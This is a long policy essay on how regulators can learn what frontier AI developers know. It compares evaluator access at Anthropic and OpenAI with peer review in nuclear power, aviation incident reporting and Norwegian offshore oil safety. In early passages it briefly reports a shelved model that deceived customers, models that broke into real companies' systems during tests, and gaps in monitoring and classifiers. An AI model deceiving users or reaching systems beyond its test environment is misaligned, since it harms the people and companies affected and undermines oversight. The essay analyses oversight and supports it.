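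OpenAI knew something important that regulators didn't, and it used the knowledge against its immediate commercial interest. This counts against the view that companies will always exploit their private information. But a company has its own good reasons not to sell a model that deceives customers. It may feel less pressure to stop using a flawed model internally, where the model can speed up research and few outsiders will notice. Regulators would learn more from a case in which a company gave up a model that was useful to it and dangerous mainly to other people.

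The public could not check whether the test was strict or whether the model failed badly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and outsiders can test it as much as they like. They would need to run the same tests on both versions to find out whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or only made it harder to detect.

### Could outsiders repeat the tests?

METR's staff assessed Anthropic using records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models themselves, as Brinsa notes. They could therefore examine Anthropic's analysis of its benchmark scores, but they did not rerun the benchmarks. A mistake in running the benchmarks would probably have carried over into METR's estimate.

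In the work at OpenAI, two people found new weaknesses in three weeks, which suggests that skill is not the main obstacle, at least for small investigations. METR has money to hire more people. According to its list of updates, it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Computing power is a bigger problem. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies devote something like 10,000 times as much computing power to their own models as ordinary users have. The figure is very rough, but even a much smaller gap would make some tests impossible to repeat outside the companies. Evaluators usually rely on the companies for help. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data, and OpenAI will pay for Transluce's computing, though neither evaluator accepted a fee.

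If evaluators were given a copy of a secret model, attackers could steal it from them. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed METR's computer systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a developer could reasonably prefer to have tests done on its own premises.

Evaluators can catch false reporting without repeating every test. Suppose Alder, the developer from the earlier examples, says that it ran a test 1,000 times, and an evaluator reads the full logs of 50 runs chosen at random. If Alder had misreported 10% of the results, the chance of finding at least one false result would be about 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Reading the logs takes a few days and little computing power. But the evaluator must be able to choose the runs, and the method won't reveal that the test was too easy. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, makes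 the related argument that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

### How the cases divide

| Case | What the company knew | How others found out | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of Anthropic's research | By August, that its estimate was close to two | METR studied private data | The benchmark estimate, but not most of the key evidence |
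| Gap in Anthropic's classifiers | Nothing until it noticed the gap | Anthropic disclosed it | The current classifiers more easily than the old ones |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | At first, not that the models had reached real systems | Anthropic disclosed them | Traces in the systems the models entered |
| Weak monitoring at OpenAI | Apparently not these weaknesses | Visiting testers found them | The repairs, if OpenAI allows another visit |
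| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The results of its own tests | Press reports | The later model, but not the shelved one |

Companies seem to know much more than outsiders about what their models can do, how fast the models are improving and how the companies use them. They know much less about the holes in their own safeguards. The experimentalists' claim that uncertainty leaves firms with little to exploit therefore fits safeguards better than it fits the models' abilities, progress and use. An official deciding whether AI research is accelerating dangerously should expect companies to choose their words carefully, while one looking for faults in monitors should expect that companies have not found them all.

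Even the second group only partly supports the experimentalists. A competent inspector might have found the misconfigured network and the eleven-month gap in a filter without comparing companies. It is harder to know how a model will behave in a situation nobody has tested, or what the evidence about self-accelerating research means. Anthropic could not determine what that evidence means even with all its data, and neither could METR.

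These cases are also a poor sample, because a company can easily admit that it missed a danger, while a danger it successfully hides never appears in the table. Suppose Alder has 20 serious faults in a year. Its engineers know about ten and disclose two. They miss the other ten, and outsiders later discover six of those. The public would hear of eight faults, six of which Alder had missed, and conclude that Alder missed 75% of its faults when it had missed half.

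A regulator could get a better answer by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count fish. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose Alder's internal log lists 40 faults. Evaluators who haven't seen the log find 20, and 10 of those are in it. The evaluators have found a quarter of the faults that Alder knew about. If they found a quarter of all the others as well, the total is:

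total faults = (40 × 20) / 10 = 80

Alder had therefore missed about 40 faults. The regulator can then count how many of the 40 logged faults Alder had reported. If Alder reported 36, it was mostly ignorant, and the regulator should concentrate on helping it search. If it reported only five, it withheld 35, and the regulator also needs inspectors and penalties. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same easy faults, and it mostly leaves out dangers that neither team would recognise. The method also requires a log whose dates Alder cannot change and evaluators who are free to look where they like. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to allowing that freedom than OpenAI's with Transluce, which lets OpenAI decide whether the evaluators may look further.

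## Do rival firms expose each other's dangers? Nuclear power and aviation

A company's competitors often employ the people best able to find faults it has missed. Supporters of peer review point to American nuclear power, where engineers from one plant have inspected others for more than forty years, and to airlines, where pilots report their own mistakes. Both industries have become much safer, but it is hard to tell how much the reviewers contributed, and in both industries reviewers have missed dangers or been unable to get them corrected.

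### Why nuclear operators began inspecting one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's rules was not enough and that the industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence". The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) explains that they had recognised that the actions of any one utility affected all of them. A company in Arizona could run its reactors perfectly and still lose its business if a careless company in Ohio frightened the public. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of what followed, treats it as a surprising success for self-regulation.

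INPO's plant reviews are close to the experimentalist cycle. About every two years, INPO sends a team of 15 to 20 people to each plant, including reactor operators from other utilities. They watch the staff handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance and training, and compare the plant with objectives that INPO and the utilities wrote together. The objectives are broad and often stricter than the law, and each plant chooses how to meet them. The next team checks whether the plant has corrected its faults. INPO has also raised its standards, so the number of plants with good ratings has stayed about the same even as plants have improved.

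The team rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced) and tells the utility's chief executive the result in private. Once a year the chief executives meet in a closed session and see the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. This is a yardstick comparison in which the worst performers lose face instead of money. Attendance at the meeting is compulsory. The chairman of one large utility said he always knew what was happening at his two reactors but was less sure about two of his coal units (Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010)).

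If a utility ignores INPO, INPO's president can go to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. Suspension could make it hard for the utility to get insurance, because the industry's mutual insurer reads INPO's evaluations. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a utility.

Only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can order a reactor to shut down. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, describes a rule that required the NRC's inspectors at each plant to read INPO's evaluations but barred them from keeping copies or basing regulatory action on them. INPO's officials argued that publicity would make plant staff less candid and managers more defensive, and that utilities would then aim only to satisfy the law.

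This candour had drawbacks for the public. The NRC published about 90 safety notices a year, but about 12 times in two years it decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In one case the problem was a relief valve that could leak and disable a safety system. Engineers at other plants learned of INPO's warning, but people living nearby did not. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. In 1982, however, the NRC had cut one kind of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work.

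### How much safer did INPO make reactors?

In the early 1980s a typical American nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and accident rate had each fallen to about a seventh of the earlier level.

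INPO compiled these figures and attributes the improvement to the industry's commitment to excellence, with INPO's support. But every operator joined at the start, so there are no plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and utilities replaced worn steam generators. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that electricity deregulation and the mergers that followed raised nuclear plants' operating performance by about 10%. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), even INPO's Jeff Place gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams.

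The rise in output is also a poor measure of safety, because a plant that puts off an inspection produces more electricity. Researchers could learn more by comparing similar plants on either side of the rating at which INPO begins making extra visits. If the plants that got extra visits went on to have fewer serious faults, the visits probably helped. But the comparison would require the ratings, which INPO keeps confidential.

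Some evidence comes from particular faults. In 2005 INPO's specialists visited plants with one type of reactor and found shortcomings in how the plants managed the parts inside the reactor vessel, where cracking had been a problem. INPO wrote to the industry, and on visits the next year it found considerable improvement and fewer departures from the agreed guidance. Experimentalists expect comparison to work this way, although INPO was again judging its own results.

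### Peach Bottom: the warnings that management ignored

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors, received years of warnings from its peers. INPO's president, Zack Pate, listed them in a letter to a director of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant. Austin (1988), a senior executive of the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

In December 1984 an INPO team found clear evidence that Peach Bottom's performance was declining, and told the company's two top executives. A year later another team gave the plant a 5, the worst rating. Its managers were defensive, so INPO sent the chief executive a special letter. In April 1986 Pate met the two executives after operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Other plants had already had similar accidents, but the plant had not trained its operators on them. At its next evaluation, INPO found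 some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room. A week later it gave the company 36 hours to shut down the reactor that was still running. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that operators had been sleeping or otherwise inattentive for at least five months, and that their supervisors knew or should have known. The company's own interviews added accounts of video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

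INPO's visitors had therefore identified bad management more than two years before the shutdown, but they couldn't make the managers change. They also didn't catch operators sleeping, perhaps because operators stay awake when watched. Their last evaluation before the shutdown was in October 1986, at about the start of the period the NRC's findings cover.

Six engineers from General Electric exposed the operators. The utility had hired them to make the shifts more professional. They complained to the utility's managers first, and when that failed they went to the NRC. Like INPO's teams, they came from outside the utility, but they were there night after night and had a regulator to complain to.

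The NRC had not done much better before the tip. Its assessment in June 1986 criticised the plant's management, and its chairman met the chief executive that November. The NRC and the peer reviewers had reached much the same conclusions. But only the NRC could close the plant, and it waited for evidence that nobody could explain away.

The closure cost the company about $250 million in plant changes, replacement electricity and its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The fine was the largest in the NRC's history, but it was about 0.5% of that cost. The threat of losing permission to operate gave the NRC its power over the company.

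After the shutdown, the company still resisted its peers, telling INPO that things were going well and at first refusing to let it read the interviews with staff. Pate eventually asked the company to send INPO's findings to its insurer, the plant's other owners and senior officials at the NRC. INPO could probably have used its influence sooner if its rules had let it tell the NRC in 1985 that it had given a plant its worst rating.

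### Davis-Besse: the danger that everyone missed

At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the reviewers gave no such warnings. In March 2002 the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through the six-inch steel, probably over several years. A steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was holding back the water. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

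INPO had given Davis-Besse its top rating. Andrew Kadak, who taught the case at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that INPO's evaluations were ineffective (MIT OpenCourseWare's *Davis Besse Assignment*). The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less. Its inspectors saw that acid deposits had formed on the lid and were clogging the air monitors, but they didn't realise what this meant.

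In 1994 the NRC compared its assessment of Davis-Besse with INPO's and found them essentially the same. Such agreement offers limited reassurance, because both reviewers may miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 20% of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of faults will escape both. But if both judge a plant by its good reputation and steady output, the share that escapes both could be close to 20%, and the second review would add little.

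A comparison between plants eventually exposed the danger. After cracked tubes turned up at another plant, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December 2001 or justify waiting. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March, when it already planned to shut down for refueling. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, then compromised on mid-February. In doing so, the NRC relied on a risk estimate that GAO found too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level the NRC generally accepted.

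An able regulator with the power to close a plant may still bargain over when to use it. CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* quotes the NRC inspector general's later finding that officials had "strong justification" for ordering an earlier shutdown. The inspector general also found that staff had considered what an unscheduled shutdown would cost the company, in keeping with the agency's goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on operators, according to the finding as reproduced in the agency's response (NRC, 2003).

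An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC had failed to learn enough from earlier experience. *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002) reported that FirstEnergy was proposing to install a leak detector that a dozen European and Canadian plants had used for a decade. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists blamed a shortage of staff time at the NRC, which had been occupied with plants that had known problems.

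Once the hole was public, INPO warned utilities in a confidential report that putting production ahead of safety might be a problem across the industry. It had managers at every American plant study the case, and its teams checked what each plant had done. The public learned about the warning because someone leaked it to the *New York Times*.

### How airlines get people to report mistakes

A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude for twenty seconds may be the only person who knows about it. The Aviation Safety Action Program, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and American airlines began in 1997 after a series of accidents, tries to get such people to speak up. As Sabel and colleagues describe it, the programme works in four steps:

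1. An employee reports a mistake, including one that may have broken the rules, and is promised lenient treatment.
2. A committee with members from the airline, the employee's union and the FAA decides by consensus what to correct.
3. If the committee can't agree, the FAA's member decides.
4. A team at the airline combines the reports with its internal audits to look for patterns, and the FAA uses the results to monitor the airline.

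Suppose a pilot's mistake has a 1% chance of being discovered and would bring a 30-day suspension. A pilot who says nothing faces an average of 0.3 days of suspension, while one who confesses faces 30. If the FAA drops the suspension for people who report themselves, it loses very little deterrence and learns of a mistake it would almost certainly have missed. The protection does not cover crimes, drug or alcohol use, or intentional disregard for safety.

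The FAA's deciding vote matters because the other two members have interests of their own. A union may want to protect a careless pilot, and an airline may not want to pay for a new procedure. Neither can block a correction that the FAA insists on. The FAA's vote also gives both of them a reason to reach an agreement they can accept.

The programme is a better example of incident reporting than of rivals examining one another, because each committee deals with one airline. In 2007, airlines began pooling much of their safety data in a national system. They were fairly comfortable doing this because they fly many of the same aircraft and do not compete by keeping safe landing procedures secret.

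A joint team of government and industry experts estimated that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. US airlines then went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major passenger crash. But they also installed better equipment, such as alarms that warn pilots of mountains ahead, so nobody can attribute the whole improvement to reporting.

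In 2009 the transportation department's inspector general found that the FAA was not getting the programme's full benefit, partly because it did not do enough to analyse the reports nationally. At American Airlines the pilots' programme lapsed in 2008, when the company and the union could not agree about discipline. Employees can therefore lose their protection if their employer stops supporting the programme.

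Reports achieve little if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. Accident investigators then found records showing that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the same airport 15,214 times since October 2021. In 85 of those cases, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had the data but had not closed the helicopter route.

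### What the Boeing 737 MAX lacked

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. It had delegated such work for decades because it could not hire enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft itself.

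During development, Boeing raised the maximum distance MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know that MCAS could now operate in low-speed flight. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. An international panel of aviation regulators had concluded in 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS.

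Boeing had a broad goal, set by the FAA's safety rules, and considerable discretion over how to meet it. But the other parts of experimentalist governance were weak or missing:

- **Reporting:** Boeing did not give the right officials a full account of how the software had changed.
- **Peer review:** The people checking Boeing's work on the FAA's behalf were Boeing employees. In a company survey in 2016, 39% of those who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, as investigators for the House of Representatives later disclosed. Foreign regulators largely accepted the FAA's judgement.
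- **Revision:** After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It sent instructions to pilots but allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

The crashes are therefore evidence against giving a company discretion without the checks that experimentalists want. They should still worry experimentalists, because American aviation already had a skilled regulator and one of the best reporting systems in any industry. That system could not have caught the fault early, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and pilots can't report a problem with software they haven't been told about.

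Engineers at Airbus would have understood the danger of relying on one sensor, but Boeing had no reason to show its chief rival an unfinished aircraft. Manufacturers guard their designs, even though airlines share information about how they fly. Frontier AI developers resemble the manufacturers more than the airlines, because they would have to show their reviewers the model they are competing to sell.

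### How frontier developers compare

| Condition | Nuclear plants | Airlines | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's disaster hurts the others | Yes | To some extent | To some extent, though customers can also switch to a rival |
| Operations are similar enough to compare | Yes, with few types of reactor | Yes, with many of the same aircraft | Partly, but much of the important detail is secret |
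| Technology changes slowly | Yes | Mostly | No |
| People can report problems safely | Partly, through INPO and the NRC | Yes, where the programme operates | Partly, with no industry-wide system like the airlines' |
| A capable regulator can stop operations | Yes | Yes | Not in most places |

World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* summarises why INPO worked, according to the commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The industry's reputation depended on its worst member, its companies could not operate without the government's permission, and no government body could match their expertise. Only the last is plainly true of frontier AI. The owner of a nuclear plant in Michigan gained no customers when one in Pennsylvania shut down. An alarming failure at Alder, the developer from the earlier examples, could bring tighter rules for everyone, but it could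 also send Alder's customers to Birch and Cedar.

The small number of developers makes this worse. In 2011 INPO could draw its reviewers from 26 utilities, many in different parts of the country. If Alder, Birch and Cedar formed a similar institute, every outside engineer on Alder's review team would work for a direct competitor. The institute could hire permanent staff instead, as INPO does for much of its work, but they would need to keep up with the field while the companies paid far more than the institute. The institute would also need advice on competition law, which can restrict what rivals tell one another.

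Speed may be an even bigger difference. Sabel and colleagues point out that American reactors come in very few types, almost all of them old, so a lesson from one plant stays useful at another for decades. At Peach Bottom, 27 months passed between INPO's first warning about declining performance and the shutdown. An AI developer could replace its main model several times in that period. A team visiting every two years would mostly be reporting on outdated models, although it could still find lasting faults in how the company supervised them.

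AI developers have begun to test one another's models. In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse, such as planning attacks. But it judged OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be at least as well aligned as its own. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

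The exercise went further than INPO does in one respect, because each company published its rival's faults by name. But both companies tested models that were already on sale, so neither learned much about what the other was using internally. The exercise was also voluntary and did not require either company to fix anything.

Commercial rivalry interfered almost at once. Around the start of August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its Claude models, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. Anthropic promised to keep access open for safety testing, which suggests that the companies can keep such testing separate from their commercial rivalry. But a company that controls its rival's access can decide what counts as a safety test.

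Developers also share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Companies benefit from warning one another about attackers, who may try the same methods on all of them, but they have less reason to admit that their own monitoring failed. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often any company has admitted this.

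The 2026 break-ins, when models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real companies' systems during tests, could have shown whether this channel works. In a system like INPO's, the first developer to notice would have warned the others, and each would have checked its own test networks and reported back. The public record doesn't show whether that happened. The disclosures could equally have come about because developers searched their records separately or because outsiders asked questions.

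The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a taskforce of signatories that could organise this kind of exchange. Outside evaluators could also make some of the comparisons without revealing one developer's secrets to another. METR did something like this when it studied four developers' internal models in the spring of 2026. But METR is in a weaker position than INPO, because a developer that dislikes its findings can end the arrangement without losing its insurance or permission to operate.

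## Does reporting lead to lasting improvement? Offshore oil, food safety and toxic chemicals

A company that learns of a fault from a rival, an evaluator or its own staff still has to fix it, and keep it fixed after the people who remember the problem have left. Norway's offshore oil industry has an unusually long record of whether companies do this, because its regulator has counted near misses in much the same way for 25 years. The count fell by more than half in a little over a decade and has changed little since. Two of the most dangerous near misses happened at the same company less than six years apart, for similar reasons.

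### How Norway supervises offshore oil

In March 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed oil workers, capsized in the North Sea and killed 123 people. At the time, Norwegian inspectors worked largely from checklists and approved equipment themselves. From 1985 the government moved to functional rules, which state the result a company must achieve but let the company choose the method.

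*The HSE regime in the Norwegian petroleum industry*, part of a 2018 Norwegian government white paper, describes companies' main duties. Guidelines name industry standards that will normally satisfy a rule, and a company that uses another method must document that this method also meets the rule. Companies must keep improving safety even when they already comply. The operator, which runs a field on behalf of its co-owners, must make sure its contractors follow the rules. Sabel and colleagues add that the operator remains liable for damage even if it followed every guideline.

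The regulator, Havtil (formerly the Petroleum Safety Authority), tries not to take over any of this responsibility. Before a mobile drilling rig can work in Norwegian waters, its owner usually needs an "acknowledgement of compliance". The regulator examines the rig and its owner's management, then states its confidence that the rig can operate within the rules. The government stresses that this is "not an approval". A company with an approval could argue after an accident that the state had accepted its methods. *The Power of Dialogue* (Forseth, 2024) found that officials refuse to suggest solutions for much the same reason, although small companies wanted more specific advice.

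Workers have an unusual amount of power. Their safety representatives can halt a job that puts people in immediate danger, without having to pay for the lost time. *Dialogue in asymmetrical power relations* (Forseth and Rosness, 2018) reports that union officials and safety representatives attend the regulator's meetings with companies, and that the regulator publishes its inspection and accident reports. When the regulator asked unions and companies to discuss a disputed new well design, they unanimously rejected it.

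Britain also moved away from uniform rules after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. British operators must submit a "safety case" for each installation, explaining how they will control routine risks, changes to the work and dangerous failures. They update it every five years. The British regulator therefore reviews an operator's argument about one platform, whereas Norway's inspectors increasingly examine the company's management system.

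### What the annual risk report changed

In the late 1990s, Norwegian unions said that offshore safety was as bad as in the 1970s, while managers said it had never been better. The regulator started an annual risk report to settle the argument. Vinnem (2025), in *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas*, recalls that both sides quickly accepted the report's figures. Vinnem helped develop the method and is not a neutral judge of its success.

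The report counts events that could have led to a major accident, such as gas leaks, sudden flows of gas or oil into a well, and ships on a collision course. It also combines them in an index:

risk index = (n_1 × w_1 + n_2 × w_2 + ...) / H

Here n_1 is the number of events of the first type, w_1 is the average number of deaths an event of that type would cause, and H is the number of hours worked. Suppose a small leak would cause 0.01 deaths on average and a serious loss of control over a well would cause 0.5. One serious loss of control counts as much as 50 small leaks, so the industry can't hide it by preventing a few small leaks.

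The earlier figures below come from Vinnem and those for 2025 from the latest report by Havtil (2026).

| Events per year, offshore Norway | Around 2000 | 2012–2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses that could have become major accidents | About 100 | Just under 40 | 32 |
| Gas and oil leaks above 0.1 kg per second | About 40 | 6 | 5 |
| Serious injuries | About 50 | 23–24 | 23 |

The regulator published these figures every year, but leaks did not fall steadily. They fell between 2003 and 2008, while the regulator and the industry association ran projects on their causes, then rose again. In 2011 the association started another project, which examined 33 leaks in detail. People working on the equipment by hand caused about 60% of them, and equipment failure caused only about 20%. Most of the human mistakes began when somebody prepared the job badly, for example by using an old drawing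 that didn't match the installed equipment. Companies compared their maintenance methods and wrote a common guideline. The number of leaks dropped to six in 2012, while the project was still running.

This suggests that companies improved when they investigated failures together, and that publishing a number was not enough. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the projects began after leaks had risen, and leaks might have fallen anyway.

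A survey of wells in 2006 led to a more lasting change. A production well should have two barriers between the oil or gas and its surroundings, so that one still holds if the other fails. The regulator collected data on 406 wells from seven companies and found weaknesses or uncertainty in 18% of the wells. (Sabel and colleagues describe this as 18% of barriers, but the regulator counted wells.) None of the companies had a perfect record. The worst wells dated from the 1990s, although others were older. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *New report* raised the possibility that companies had cut costs during that busy decade.

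The companies set up a forum on the condition of wells, and in October 2008 the industry association issued the first version of what are now Offshore Norge's *Recommended Guidelines for Well Integrity* (2017). The annual report began to grade wells on a scale from green (two working barriers) to red. The regulator had asked a new question, found an industry-wide problem, and added a measure to track it. This is close to a full experimentalist cycle, except that the companies' guidelines were only recommendations.

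### Snorre A and Gullfaks C

On 28 November 2004 the crew of Snorre A, a platform operated by Statoil (now Equinor), pulled a length of pipe out of a well, which drew gas up from the reservoir. The gas escaped through a worn section of the well and bubbled up through the sea under the platform, where it neared an explosive concentration. The crew stopped it after nearly half a day by pumping in heavy drilling mud. Terje Overvik, a Statoil executive, said "We must learn from this incident" in a statement published by Equinor (2005).

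In May 2010 Statoil lost one of the two barriers in a well at another platform, Gullfaks C, and gas reached the platform. The company evacuated 89 people and took two months to restore the barrier. The regulator said that "only chance" had prevented a blowout or explosion, according to BBC's *Statoil to step up safety efforts*. Overvik's successor said in Equinor's *Gullfaks incident entails drill routine changes* (2010) that it was "imperative we learn from this". A month later somebody left a drain valve open during a test on Gullfaks B, and 730 kilograms of gas escaped within an hour. Meland's *Code red* explains that the automatic shutdown would have stopped the leak quickly, but workers had disabled it while trying to stop the leak themselves.

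The regulator ordered Statoil to find out why its reforms after Snorre A hadn't worked. Statoil hired IRIS, a Norwegian research institute, which interviewed employees and contractors. IRIS (2011) found that many of the reforms were sensible and had helped to correct the breaches the regulator had identified. But they conflicted with each other. Statoil demanded more detailed planning and risk assessment while also trying to simplify its rulebook. In 2007 it merged with Hydro's oil business and copied much of its own rulebook into Hydro's. Workers then found contradictory requirements for the same job. Statoil also replaced much of the management at Gullfaks C shortly before the accident, and the new managers knew too little about the field.

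IRIS also found that Statoil seemed more interested in closing the regulator's orders than in learning. Employees were nervous about more accidents and orders, so the company introduced too many measures too quickly. Senior managers tended to blame mistakes on staff misusing the company's systems, and rarely asked whether the systems were at fault.

The national count of near misses fell during these years. An industry can therefore get better at preventing common faults while one of its largest companies fails to correct the causes of a rare disaster. The Norwegian index gives serious events more weight, but it counts them only after they happen, and a badly organised drilling team may not cause one for years.

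### Why companies learned separately

Sabel and colleagues think the regulator could have done more to spread lessons between companies. It assigned a team to each major operator, warned that operator about its weaknesses and threatened penalties if necessary. The regulator learned a lot about Statoil this way, but supervising operators one by one did little to make other companies check for the same faults. The regulator also concentrated on operators, while contractors did much of the work. An operator that relied on several contractors could not always solve a problem within the regulator's short deadlines.

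The regulator also concentrated on risks that engineers could calculate before work began, and paid less attention to what companies learned while drilling. Unions and safety managers cared a great deal about injuries, but injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. BP's refinery in Texas City had a very low injury rate before a fire in 2005 killed 15 people. Sabel and colleagues make this point well, but they also praise a Norwegian drilling consortium for going more than a thousand days without an injury that kept someone off work. That record is very weak evidence that the consortium was avoiding blowouts.

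The industry did have ways to share its experience. A group of drilling managers had met since 2002, and a task force later analysed well accidents every month and published some of them as exercises. In a typical case, someone on a platform asks a geologist onshore for a number, the distracted geologist says to look it up in a table, and the person picks the wrong number. Engineers can learn a lot from such cases, but some companies did not let their managers take part. Companies that did could decide at the last moment how much to publish, and nobody had to change anything after reading a case.

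Sabel and colleagues argue that the regulator need only reinterpret companies' existing duty to manage safety to make them take part and respond. Compulsion might make managers less frank, but a regulator could reduce that risk by keeping the discussion confidential and requiring each company only to state briefly whether it had the same weakness and what it had done about it.

### Critics of a lenient regulator

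Environmentalists and unions, by contrast, complained that the regulator was too soft. Statoil paid a fine of 80 million kroner for Snorre A but only 30 million for Gullfaks C, partly because the second investigation took so long. The regulator found 40 breaches at Gullfaks C but did not report the company to the police, who investigated anyway. Vedeld (2013) quotes an adviser to the environmental group Bellona who accused the regulator of a "naïve belief in dialogue".

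Norway's Office of the Auditor General later examined the regulator's work, mainly from 2013 to 2017. Its *Investigation of the PSA's follow-up of health, safety and environment* found that the regulator had only a limited effect on how companies managed safety in the cases it studied. The regulator had let the Goliat platform in the Barents Sea start production before its owner had made it safe. The Barents Observer (2019) counted 57 reported safety problems there since 2015, including ten gas leaks. The regulator halted production in 2017 because electrical faults could have caused a major accident. It was therefore willing to use its strongest power, but it did so late.

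The auditor recommended that the regulator check more often that companies had corrected their breaches, and use tougher penalties where necessary. The first recommendation addresses the problem at Statoil better, because heavier penalties alone could have made the company even more anxious to close orders quickly. But checks work only if companies can't stage what inspectors see, and one safety representative told researchers that staff did some "window dressing" before the regulator's visits. Forseth points out that the auditor didn't want the regulator to give up dialogue.

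Since about 2013 the industry has made little further progress on most measures. Vinnem suspects that the fall in oil prices was partly responsible, because operators renegotiated contracts and their suppliers cut back. Vinnem also thinks companies have become content with "good enough" and, for instance, reuse an old risk assessment for a new installation. Another possibility is that companies had already made the easiest improvements.

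The latest figures are mixed. In 2025 the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed platforms nearly doubled, although the part most important for safety shrank somewhat. In Havtil's survey, more than 40% of workers said poor maintenance had reduced safety, but answers overall were slightly more positive than in 2023. Havtil's *Knowledge acquisition for temporarily plugged and abandoned wells* reports that the number of temporarily abandoned wells with orange or red ratings rose from 17 in 2022 to 33 in 2024. In an audit of the Statfjord C platform, Havtil found seven breaches, including a failure to notify it properly about well incidents.

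On the other hand, by Havtil's definition there has been no major accident on a Norwegian offshore installation since 1990. A regulator that had failed completely would probably not have that record. But the public can't see which companies are falling behind, because the annual report identifies companies and platforms only by code when it compares them. Each company knows its own code and can see where it stands, but its customers and neighbours can't put pressure on it. Vinnem wants the regulator to name at least the larger companies. A fair comparison would need data on more than near misses, because most companies have only a few each year.

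### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

Norwegian companies had to act on their plans, even if they sometimes did so badly. Some American states required companies to make plans but not to carry them out. In 1989 Massachusetts passed a law that required factories to study how they used toxic chemicals and plan how to use less. Thirteen other states adopted similar laws. Legislators hoped that managers would discover savings they had overlooked and carry out the plans voluntarily.

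The economist Lori Bennear tested this idea in *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007), using the toxic releases that about 31,000 factories reported to the federal government. Bennear compared changes in states with planning laws to changes elsewhere, which removes trends that affected every state. Suppose that releases per factory fall from 100 tonnes to 80 in states without a law and to 56 in states with one. The estimated effect of the law is then only the difference between 80 and 56, a reduction of 30%.

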